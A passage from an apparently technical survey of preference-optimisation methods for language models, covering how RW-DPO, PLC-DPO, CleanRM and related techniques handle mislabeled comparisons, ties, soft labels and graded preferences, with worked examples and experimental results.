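RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives every comparison its own reliability w between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label becomes

wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d).

This is the mixture likelihood again, with a separate flip rate of 1 − w for each pair. At w = 1 the model trains on the pair as in DPO, at w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on it with the label reversed.

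One free weight per label would make the problem trivial. The likelihood is a straight-line function of w, so the best fit would set w to 1 wherever the policy agreed with the label and to 0 wherever it disagreed. Luo and colleagues therefore charge for every departure from full reliability. Writing u = −log w, the charge is

λu − u²/(2a) while u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps w at exactly 1 for labels that the policy contradicts only mildly. It then flattens, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. Developers set the penalty through two numbers that are easier to interpret. The cut, c, is how strongly the policy must contradict a label before the label's weight falls, and it determines λ = e^c − 1. The saturation weight, w_sat, is the value of w at which the penalty stops rising, and it determines a = −log(w_sat)/λ.

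Training alternates between the weights and the policy. Margins grow as the policy becomes more confident, so the method divides each one by a robust measure of their spread, based on the median instead of the mean. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract an average, so a negative value of z always means that the policy contradicts the label. With m = 2σ(z) − 1 and v = max(0, λ + log(w)/a), the new weight is

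w = 1 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min{1, v(1 − m) / [2|m|(1 + v)]}.

In an example pair, a fluent but false answer was labeled as preferred. The policy's margin for that answer is −0.6 and the spread is 0.3, so z is −2 and m is −0.76. The language-model experiment used c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005, which give λ = 1.34 and a = 3.96. The pair starts with w = 1, and the steps are as follows.

1. Since z is below −0.85, the weight changes. The first update gives w = 0.66.
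2. The lower weight reduces v from 1.34 to 1.24, and the next update gives 0.64, where w settles.
3. The policy now trains on the pair with a gradient weight of (2w − 1)σ(d)σ(−d) / [wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d)], which is 0.14. In DPO it would be 0.65.
4. Suppose that by the next epoch, or pass through the data, the margin has fallen to −0.9 with the same spread, so z is −3. The reliability settles at 0.57 and the gradient weight at 0.06.

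If the policy's ranking instead came to match the label, w would return to 1. At these settings w never falls below 0.54, so the method can remove almost all of a label's effect but can't reverse the label. With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, however, repeated updates at z = −2 would take w from 0.73 to 0.65, then 0.61, and eventually 0, at which point the policy would train on the reversed label.

Luo and colleagues prove that the method can recover the direction of preferences and identify most of the flipped labels even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof applies to a model in which reward differences are weighted sums of known features. It also requires that the true differences grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the starting fit points in nearly the right direction. The proof does not cover the settings used for the language model.

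### How precise the flags are when the answers are known

Simulations offer the easiest test because the researchers know which labels were flipped. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed labels only on obvious pairs, those with true differences of at least 3.5, and counted the comparisons that each method flagged.

| Method | Share of flips flagged | Share of correct labels flagged | Share of flags that were flips |
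|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the worst-fitting pairs | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Offset for each pair (as in R3M) | 99% | 34.5% | 19% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

Simple discarding detected flipped pairs as well as RW-DPO did here, but its estimation error was far higher when the data had no flips, at 0.722 compared with 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.162 for DPO. PLC-DPO doesn't make a yes-or-no decision about whether a pair is flipped, so its row counts the pairs for which "flipped" was the most probable state.

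Better detection made RW-DPO only slightly more accurate than the mixture loss, which applies a single correction based on a known flip rate. RW-DPO's estimation error was 0.381 with random flips and 0.526 when flips depended on an unrelated feature, in each case 0.004 lower than the mixture loss's error. This difference was consistent across repeated simulations, but it was much smaller than RW-DPO's advantage over DPO, which was 0.25 with random flips and 0.14 with feature-dependent flips. At a 40% rate of feature-dependent flips, no method recovered the direction of the preferences. The researchers also tuned every method on clean validation labels, which most developers don't have.

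### A matched test on a language model

For their language-model test, Luo and colleagues used PLC-DPO's training recipe and evaluation code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. RW-DPO used plain DPO for the first 7% of updates. Both cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each trained policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

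| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held their win rates while the other methods declined, and the two are effectively tied. RW-DPO's apparent rise means little because its standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points at 30% flips.

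Neither result came from finding most of the flips. At a 10% flip rate, RW-DPO flagged about 2,540 comparisons, of which about 610 were flips, and missed roughly 1,370 other flips. The share of flagged comparisons that were flips rose to 40% at a 20% flip rate and 50% at 30%, while the share of flips it caught stayed near 30%. Some of the unflipped comparisons it flagged may have had wrong labels from the start, but the experiment can't identify them.

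PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its corrections to flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues calculated how much of each pair's loss came from the reversed label, and found an average of about 11%. When flipped pairs made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, they received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction. The researchers had to reconstruct these figures from the final model because PLC-DPO doesn't store the corrections it makes during training, so the figures may miss pairs that looked flipped halfway through training but not at the end.

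### Where the improvement comes from

Both methods also beat DPO when trained on the original labels. Errors already in UltraFeedback might explain that, but results after one epoch suggest that something else contributes. The table gives each method's advantage over DPO in percentage points, with all win rates measured against the same clean-label policy.

| Method | One epoch, no added flips | One epoch, 30% flips | Two epochs, no added flips | Two epochs, 30% flips |
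|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 10.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| RW-DPO | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 20.6 |

After one epoch, the advantage over DPO was slightly larger with 10% flips (11.2 points for PLC-DPO and 12.6 for RW-DPO) than with none, but at 30% it was only about half as large. If the benefit came mainly from correcting flips, it should have kept growing with the flip rate. After two epochs, the advantage did grow with the flip rate, mostly because DPO's win rate fell much further with flips.

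Accuracy on clean held-out comparisons also suggests that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not restore the true labels, since doing so should have improved the ranking of clean pairs as well as the policies' answers. At a 30% flip rate, the two-epoch policies trained with PLC-DPO and RW-DPO ranked 61.0% and 61.2% of pairs correctly. DPO and cDPO reached 65.3% and 66.9%, although the judge rated their policies' answers lowest.

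One plausible explanation is that both methods change how strongly the policy trains on pairs it contradicts, whether or not those labels are wrong. In the worked example, RW-DPO removes almost four fifths of a pair's influence at a reliability of 0.64. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO also reduce the weight of strong contradictions. The total amount of reversal can't explain the results, because cDPO with a 10% flip rate puts 10% of every pair's loss on the reversed label, about the same as PLC-DPO's average, but its win rate was 9.8 points lower than PLC-DPO's. A direct test would apply the same set of RW-DPO weights to pairs chosen at random. If the win rate stayed about the same, finding the flips would have contributed little.

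### Evidence from outside the noisy labels

A model has a better chance of catching an error if its evidence doesn't all come from the labels under suspicion. SelectiveRM, the reward-modelling method that Pan and colleagues tested after running Cleanlab on public datasets, compares each response with others that have a similar meaning. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of matching one collection of items to another. One collection contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the responses with the model's predictions. The cost of matching item i to item j is

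distance between the two texts' embeddings + loss between label i and prediction j.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Suppose a clear, correct answer is labeled "bad", but the model predicts "good" for it and for similar answers. Matching the answer to one of those predictions gives a high loss, and matching it to a distant response with the prediction "bad" gives a large distance. If the method has to match only 80% of the data, it will leave out items like this one, for which every match has a high loss or a large distance.

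The best share to match was about 1 minus the flip rate, so SelectiveRM also requires an estimate of that rate. With flips added to the data, SelectiveRM reduced the squared prediction error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. Dropping items without using the distances reduced it to 0.065, so comparing similar responses added little. When Pan and colleagues used the reward model to train a Qwen policy, the policy's safety score on the HarmBench test rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

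The embeddings came from an existing reward model and stayed fixed, so the injected flips did not affect them, but the predictions came from a model trained on the noisy labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones are. If annotators regularly reward confident falsehoods, the wrong labels will also be consistent with their neighbours.

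A small set of trusted labels supplies evidence of a different kind. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate two error rates for every response. The first, μ, is the chance that a good response receives the label "bad", and the second, ν, is the chance that a bad response receives the label "good". Counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, they replace each recorded label r with

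(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. The corrected labels then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a truly good response and 0 for a truly bad one. A neural network learns the error rates by again using optimal transport, this time to match the corrected labels to the trusted ones among responses with similar embeddings.

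The reward model then trains on a loss like rDPO's, using each response's own rates. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased when the estimated rates are correct, but they explain that developers can't generally identify the rates from noisy labels alone. The correction requires μ + ν to be below 1, so one of the two rates can exceed 50%. The method can therefore correct for a false answer that annotators call good 70% of the time, if the trusted labels include enough similar answers to reveal the problem.

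SelectiveRM and CleanRM both use judgements of single responses, such as likes or clicks, instead of comparisons, so neither has been shown to correct comparisons. Pan and colleagues chose single-response feedback for CleanRM because users provide it naturally.

Learned reweighting, which developers can apply to DPO, uses trusted comparisons without estimating any flip rate. Before each update, the method asks how a small training step on a noisy pair would change the loss on the trusted pairs. For a step of size s, that change is approximately

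−s · (gradient of the noisy pair's loss) · (gradient of the trusted loss).

If a noisy pair's gradient points in a similar direction to the trusted pairs' gradient, a training step on the noisy pair would reduce the trusted loss, so the pair gets more weight. Reversing a label in DPO reverses the direction of its gradient, so training on a mislabeled pair tends to increase the trusted loss, and the pair gets less weight. The method works only for the kinds of comparisons the trusted pairs cover. Trusted pairs about physics help little in weighting a disputed comparison of jokes, and if the trusted set is very small, the weights may overfit to it.

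### Can a badly trained model judge its own labels?

Most of these methods are open to the objection that they are circular, because a model that has learned the wrong preference from bad labels will flag the correct labels as likely errors. In the earlier example, confident falsehoods win 62% of the labels and correct answers win 38%. A policy trained on those pairs favours the falsehoods, so the labels it contradicts are the correct ones. If the method halves the weight of those labels, the falsehoods' share of the total weight rises to 77%, and further training makes the correct labels look even more like errors.

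The same process can remove labels that record a real but less common preference, much as RGPO, the Dawid–Skene method described earlier, can give low reliability scores to a consistent minority. It can also remove close comparisons, which Luo and colleagues identify as the only ones that show how large the reward differences are.

Xu and colleagues argue that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a model early in training can identify wrong labels reasonably well. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO likewise begin with ordinary DPO. This approach helps when flips are random, because most labels on any kind of pair are still right, but not when annotators repeat the same mistake, because the mistake is then a general pattern too.

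PLC-DPO also blocks the policy from lowering its loss by changing a pair's state within a single update. But the next update recomputes the states from the changed policy, so a mistaken judgement can still reinforce itself over time. Cho and colleagues checked for this and also tested the method on injected flips and human disagreement. They report that its decisions were stable and could tell flipped pairs from weak preferences. The chance-level targeting that Luo and colleagues measured is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method can tell the two apart, at least for the final model in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

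RW-DPO reduces a label's weight only when the policy strongly contradicts it, and restores the weight if the policy later agrees with the label. Its flags became more accurate between the first and second epochs, whereas a vicious circle would have made them less accurate. However, the one-epoch runs used a lower cutoff, which makes the method flag weaker contradictions, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement. The test also used only randomly flipped labels.

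Luo and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method, RW-DPO, for flips that depend on content. Suppose the true preference follows one direction in feature space, and the flips affect exactly the pairs that a second direction ranks the opposite way. Even if these pairs are a minority, the recorded labels follow the second direction almost perfectly. DPO moves towards that direction, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO result, stays near it.

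Developers can use the flags to choose which comparisons people should recheck, rather than acting on the model's judgement alone. In the matched test at a 10% flip rate, rechecking the roughly 2,540 flagged pairs would have uncovered about 610 flips, compared with about 254 in a random sample of the same size. Careful reviewers could then correct the mistakes and keep the minority preferences. They would also need to check a random sample of unflagged pairs, because a model that shares the annotators' bias won't flag the errors that bias causes.

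## How can ties and strength of preference be used in training?

An annotator usually knows whether a choice was close but can't say so when forced to pick one of two responses. If annotators can declare a tie or grade their preference, the developer learns something about the size of the reward difference without relying on a model trained on the same labels.

### What a forced choice throws away

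Many developers remove close pairs so that near-random choices don't count as clear preferences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the Llama 3 team trained DPO only on pairs where annotators had called one response "better" or "significantly better". This filtering can discard a large share of the data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped ties before training, which removed 22% of HelpSteer2's 8,677 comparisons and 6% of the 38,459 in its successor, HelpSteer3.

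Two statistical models from long before language models extend Bradley–Terry to cover ties. Let d be the margin of A over B. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, an annotator perceives d plus some random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α:

P(A better) = σ(d − α), P(B better) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = the remainder.

Davidson's 1970 model instead keeps the ratio of wins to losses at e^d, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

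P(A better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)), P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) · P(A better).

Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives α = log 3 (about 1.1) and ν = 1.

| Margin of A over B | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
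| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

The effect of discarding ties depends on which model describes the annotators. If they follow Davidson's model, fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining labels still recovers the true margin. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, the fitted margin is too large. In the second case, at a true margin of 2, A wins 94% of the untied comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them learns a margin of 2.8.

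Ties are also informative about pairs that aren't close, because a low rate of ties shows that the margin is large. Under the Rao–Kupper model with these settings, one label that allows ties gives about as much information about a margin of 2 as two forced choices. At a margin of 0, it gives only about 12% more information than one forced choice.

### Training a policy on ties

Either model can replace Bradley–Terry in DPO. The loss is −log P(win) for a pair with a winner and −log P(tie) for a tied pair. Chen and colleagues call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D. A tied pair pulls its margin towards zero and has no effect when the margin is already zero. At a margin of 2, a tied pair's gradient weight is 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D.

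One experiment tested the losses on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 translations of each source sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the policy worse. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same data, did about as well as DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, and their policies stayed closer to the reference model. Experiments on summarisation gave similar results.

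The larger difference was in how the policies treated new tied pairs. With β at 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave these ties margins with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13, so in most of them it assigned one response or the other a near-certain probability of being preferred. The standard deviation for DPO-RK was 1.3. When the researchers used the margins to classify pairs as tied or clear, DPO-RK correctly classified more of the ties than DPO (72% against 33%) but fewer of the clear pairs (75% against 87%).

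No human annotator declared any of these ties. For summaries, the tie for each prompt was the pair with the smallest margin under a DPO model. People may call a tie because both answers are poor or because they don't understand the subject, and the experiments didn't test such cases.

### Soft labels from divided votes

Several votes on a pair provide similar information without a tie option. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators prefer A. A majority vote turns this into a plain label for A, and the DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. A soft label keeps the share, q = 0.7, and uses it to weight the losses for the two possible labels:

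loss = qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d),

where ℓ(d) is the ordinary loss, −log σ(d). This equals the average loss over the ten separate votes. It has the same form as cDPO, but q comes from the votes on this pair instead of an assumed flip rate for the whole dataset. Training stops when σ(d) = 0.7, at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

With only ten votes, the share is uncertain, and the standard error of the fitted margin is about 0.7, nearly as large as the margin. If all ten annotators choose A, q is 1 and the margin has no finite stopping point. Adding half a vote to each side before computing the share would put the stopping point at 3.0.

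*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead uses q to replace each response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both responses' likelihoods. With q = 0.7, the preferred side of the comparison weights the log-likelihoods of A and B by 0.7 and 0.3, and the other side swaps these weights. The difference between the two sides is then 2q − 1 = 0.4 times the original margin d, so the loss becomes −log σ((2q − 1)d). The table compares the gradient weights for a 7–3 vote.

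| Margin of A over B | Majority label | Soft label, weighted losses | Soft label, geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

Both soft-label losses give a pair the same weight at the start of training, and that weight is zero if the vote is evenly split. But geometric averaging keeps widening the margin on an unevenly split pair, so with enough training a 7–3 vote would produce the same certainty as a unanimous one. It also does nothing to reduce a large margin on a 5–5 pair, whereas the weighted losses pull that margin back to zero.

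The paper nevertheless found that geometric averaging produced better responses than binary labels or weighted losses, and it attributes the gain over binary labels to less over-optimisation. Policies trained with weighted losses matched the recorded preferences much more closely but wrote worse responses. A policy can therefore predict annotators' votes well without writing the answers they would prefer.

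### Offsets and weights for graded preferences

Many datasets ask each annotator how much better the preferred response is. Meta's Llama 2 reward model, from 2023, used these grades to set a strength offset, m, which training subtracts from the margin:

loss = −log σ(d − m).

Afsharrad and colleagues give one set of offsets that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At a margin of 2, a label of "significantly better" has a gradient weight of 0.73, compared with 0.12 without the offset, so training continues to widen the margin. ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to DPO. Chen and colleagues note that ODPO with a single fixed offset is the same as DPO-RK trained without ties.

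An offset also widens the margin when annotators disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators call A significantly better and 20 call B significantly better. Bradley–Terry training converges to a margin of 1.4, while training with an offset of 3 converges to 4.1. If the majority is wrong, the offset makes the error larger.

HelpSteer2-Preference, which adds graded comparisons to HelpSteer2, compares offsets with multiplying the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference, so that a "significantly better" label counts three times. If 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B significantly better, B now gets two thirds of the total weight. The reward model's scores then reflect strength of preference, which the Borda count ignores, but only if different annotators mean the same thing by "significantly".

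A third approach turns grades into soft labels, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. These correspond to stopping margins of 2.9 and 0.6. All three approaches require the developer to choose the numbers.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues instead treat the grades as an ordinal regression problem, in which the labels have an order but no fixed spacing. As in the Rao–Kupper model, the annotator perceives the reward difference plus noise. Several thresholds, rather than one, divide the possible differences into grades, and training fits the thresholds together with the rewards. With three labels (A, tie and B), their symmetric version is exactly the Rao–Kupper model.

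Suppose the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's reward is 2 higher than B's. The probability of each label is the difference between the logistic function's values at two neighbouring thresholds:

- A significantly better: σ(2 − 3) = 27%
- A better: σ(2 − 1.5) − σ(2 − 3) = 35%
- A slightly better: σ(2 − 0.5) − σ(2 − 1.5) = 20%
- tie: σ(2 + 0.5) − σ(2 − 0.5) = 11%
- B better by any amount: 8%

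A "slightly better" label is most probable at a margin of 1, so training on it lowers larger margins and raises smaller ones. With a strength offset, the same label would always raise the margin.

The thresholds need a penalty on their size. If every margin falls within the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss, so training would otherwise increase them without limit.

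The table averages the results over six combinations of model and dataset, with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each trained as a reward model on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on HelpSteer3.

| Use of strength | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Weighted loss | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Soft label | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 0.785 | 0.638 |

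Symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and one of the three simpler approaches was best in 4. The best simple approach varied with the model and dataset, which supports the researchers' claim that hand-picked numbers don't transfer well. But they trained with a single random seed, and many of the differences are small.

These comparisons don't include a model trained without strength ratings. In a separate test with Llama, the model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, while the one trained with symmetric thresholds misranked 282. The average size of the margin on misranked pairs also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs. Some of the fall may only reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on the thresholds also limits the rewards.

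The learned thresholds helped predict strength of preference. On 448 test pairs, the model's predicted grade was within one step of the recorded grade 73% of the time. The researchers also added thresholds to the simpler reward models after training, and the best of these models reached 49%.

### When the noise varies by prompt

All of these models assume that annotators are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues allow the noise to vary. In their choice model, each prompt has a noise scale q (no longer the vote share), and the probability of choosing the first response is

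σ((r₁ − r₂)/q).

With a reward difference of 2, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time if q is 1 and 73% if q is 2. A difference of 1 with q = 1 also gives 73%. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt and its q by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't tell from binary choices whether annotators found the responses similar or judged them inconsistently.

Known strength offsets can remove this ambiguity, because they are in fixed reward units and don't change when the rewards and q do. Suppose each comparison has the score

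(reward difference − m)/q.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores for a prompt determine q and all the reward differences unless we can assign a number h to each response so that every offset equals h(preferred response) − h(other response).

Suppose that among three responses, A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. If the offsets are 1, 1 and 2, they equal the differences between the values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so q cannot be determined. If all three offsets are 1, no such values exist. If the scores are then 0.5, 0 and 1, adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the reward differences, because those for A–B and B–C add up to the one for A–C. This leaves −0.5 = −(1 + 1 − 1)/q, so q = 2.

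Real datasets rarely allow this calculation. No prompt in HelpSteer2 and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 meet the condition, excluding pairs that compare a response with itself. The theorem also assumes exact scores, but developers have only labels.

### Subtracting the offset before or after dividing

The training method, UNM-DPO (uncertainty-normalised margin DPO), has two versions:

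- offset subtracted after dividing: loss = −log σ(d/q − m)
- offset subtracted before dividing: loss = −log σ((d − m)/q)

Suppose the offset m is 2. Dividing the margin by q and then subtracting m gives a positive score only when the margin exceeds mq, which is 2 when q is 1 and 4 when q is 2. Subtracting m first keeps the threshold at 2 for every prompt, and a larger q only makes the loss less sensitive to the margin.

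At a margin of 3, the gradient weight is 0.27 when q is 1. When q is 2, the weight rises to 0.31 if the offset is subtracted after dividing by q, and falls to 0.19 if it is subtracted before. Subtracting after dividing can therefore give more weight to a noisier prompt, which makes sense if annotators say "significantly better" only when a difference stands out from the noise. Subtracting before dividing suits annotators who use each grade for a fixed difference in quality.

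Since most prompts have only one pair, UNM-DPO can't estimate q separately for each prompt. Instead, it divides the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then calculates margins for the group it wasn't trained on. A small network learns to predict q, which is limited to between ½ and 2, from features of the prompt. Prompts on which the pilots' margins are smaller than the offsets tend to get a larger q. The developer then freezes the network and trains the final policy.

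Response length can distort these estimates, because a margin sums log-probabilities over every token. Khorasani and colleagues give an example of two prompts that are identical except that response lengths vary more for one, and that prompt gets a larger q. Their strongest variant, ULNM-DPO-WR, therefore divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in that response. It also subtracts the offset before dividing by q.

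### Results against DPO

The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3. A reward model judged answers to 800 prompts against those of a DPO policy, with ties counted as half a win. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, with scores adjusted for length.

| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 16.4% |
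| ODPO | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Fixed offsets, q = 1 | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| UNM-DPO, offset after dividing | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| UNM-DPO, offset before dividing | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| SimPO | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Length-normalised offsets, q = 1 | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Without length normalisation, the learned scale added about 1 point to the win rate of fixed offsets, well within the margin of error. It added about 5 points with a 1-billion-parameter model. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens and ignores strength ratings, beat both versions of UNM-DPO on the first measure, so length normalisation probably matters a good deal. But it doesn't account for the whole lead of ULNM-DPO-WR, because that policy won 57.7% of direct comparisons against the same method with q fixed at 1 (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

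The main results come from one training seed, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs. The pilot policies also require computation that DPO doesn't.

Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that q recovers annotation noise. A large q may mean that annotators were inconsistent, that the task was hard or unclear, or that the pilots made errors. In one of their earlier versions, they trained a network to predict disagreement between annotators, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement on prompts it hadn't seen. A policy trained with the resulting scale still beat DPO on 56% of 400 prompts, so a varying scale can apparently improve training without identifying the noisy prompts.

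### Do stronger ratings predict agreement?

Offsets and thresholds are useful only if the grades reflect how strong the preferences are. In the memory study described earlier, people repeated strong choices somewhat more often than slight ones. Khorasani and colleagues tested the grades in HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator's judgement at a time. They kept cases where at least two other annotators had judged the pair and all of them preferred the same response, then checked whether the held-out annotator agreed.

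| Average strength among the others (1 to 3) | Held-out judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.4% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest groups is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3. Stronger ratings therefore predict agreement in this dataset, but the agreement is suspiciously high. Two annotators normally agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, and even requiring the others to be unanimous seems unlikely to raise this to 100%. Filtering is one possible explanation. The released HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and a similar filter on HelpSteer3 could produce this pattern by itself. For example, a filter that removed ratings more than two steps apart could keep a slight preference for A alongside a slight preference for B, but would remove a strong preference for A alongside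 that same slight preference for B.

The test also can't show why strong ratings are more reproducible. Annotators may give them when the reward difference is large or when the prompt is easy to judge consistently, and either would increase agreement. And it doesn't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is the same size as the next one, although UNM-DPO treats the steps as equal with its default offsets of 1, 2 and 3.

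## What does an anchor or baseline utility add?

Graded preferences can show how far apart two responses are, but not whether either is good. An anchor provides a baseline utility, and training compares each response with that baseline, either in addition to or instead of comparing it with the other response. In principle, this distinguishes a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones, but someone has to choose or estimate the baseline.

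### What a comparison leaves open

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose preferred responses deserve about 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones about 6. If the model already writes at a level of 9, training it to make the preferred responses more likely can make it worse, even though every label is correct. This situation is common, as models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

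DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it doesn't determine where either one ends up. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the preferred response rose by 6 and that of the other fell by 4. The loss would be the same if they had risen by 12 and 2, or fallen by 5 and 15. In the last case, the policy has become less likely to produce either response and more likely to produce text that nobody compared.

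### KTO's reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. Let s be log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training. With equal weights for the two labels, the loss is

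1 − σ(β(s − z₀)) for a desirable response, and
1 − σ(β(z₀ − s)) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of s over the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averages s over the mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. KTO treats z₀ as a constant when updating the policy.

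To use comparison data, they label the preferred response in each pair desirable and the other undesirable, an assumption they call naive. When both responses are good, one is therefore mislabeled even if the annotator made no mistake.

KTO's loss is bounded, and its gradient weight is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), where u = β(s − z₀). Like Dr. DPO, it therefore gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such a label may be wrong, or may belong to a hard example that the model needs.

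An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model suggests that the bounded shape of KTO's loss matters more than its anchor, z₀. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO scored 40.0% and KTO 53.5%. Removing z₀ lowered KTO's score to 49.5%, while replacing the bounded loss with the logarithm that DPO uses lowered it to 42.5%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. Suppose 60% of labels favour A over B and β is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 58, so if the reference model favoured B by 100 to 1, the policy will still produce B more often. A KTO update always raises A relative to B. But this argument compares DPO's optimal policy with a single KTO update, and DPO's updates also favour A until the policy reaches that optimum. KTO has no such stopping point, so given enough training it favours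 A much as it would if every label did.

### Anchoring to the starting model

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) uses the reference model itself as the baseline. Let r be the implied reward, βs, which is zero for every response when training starts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two losses:

APO-zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
APO-down = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l).

APO-zero raises the preferred response's probability above its starting value and lowers the rejected response's probability below its own starting value. Apart from a constant, it equals KTO's loss on a pair with z₀ set to zero. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. Neither loss requires an estimate of the anchor, but to choose between them the developer has to know whether the preferred responses are better than what the model already writes.

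The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same prompts. The table gives the average change across 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

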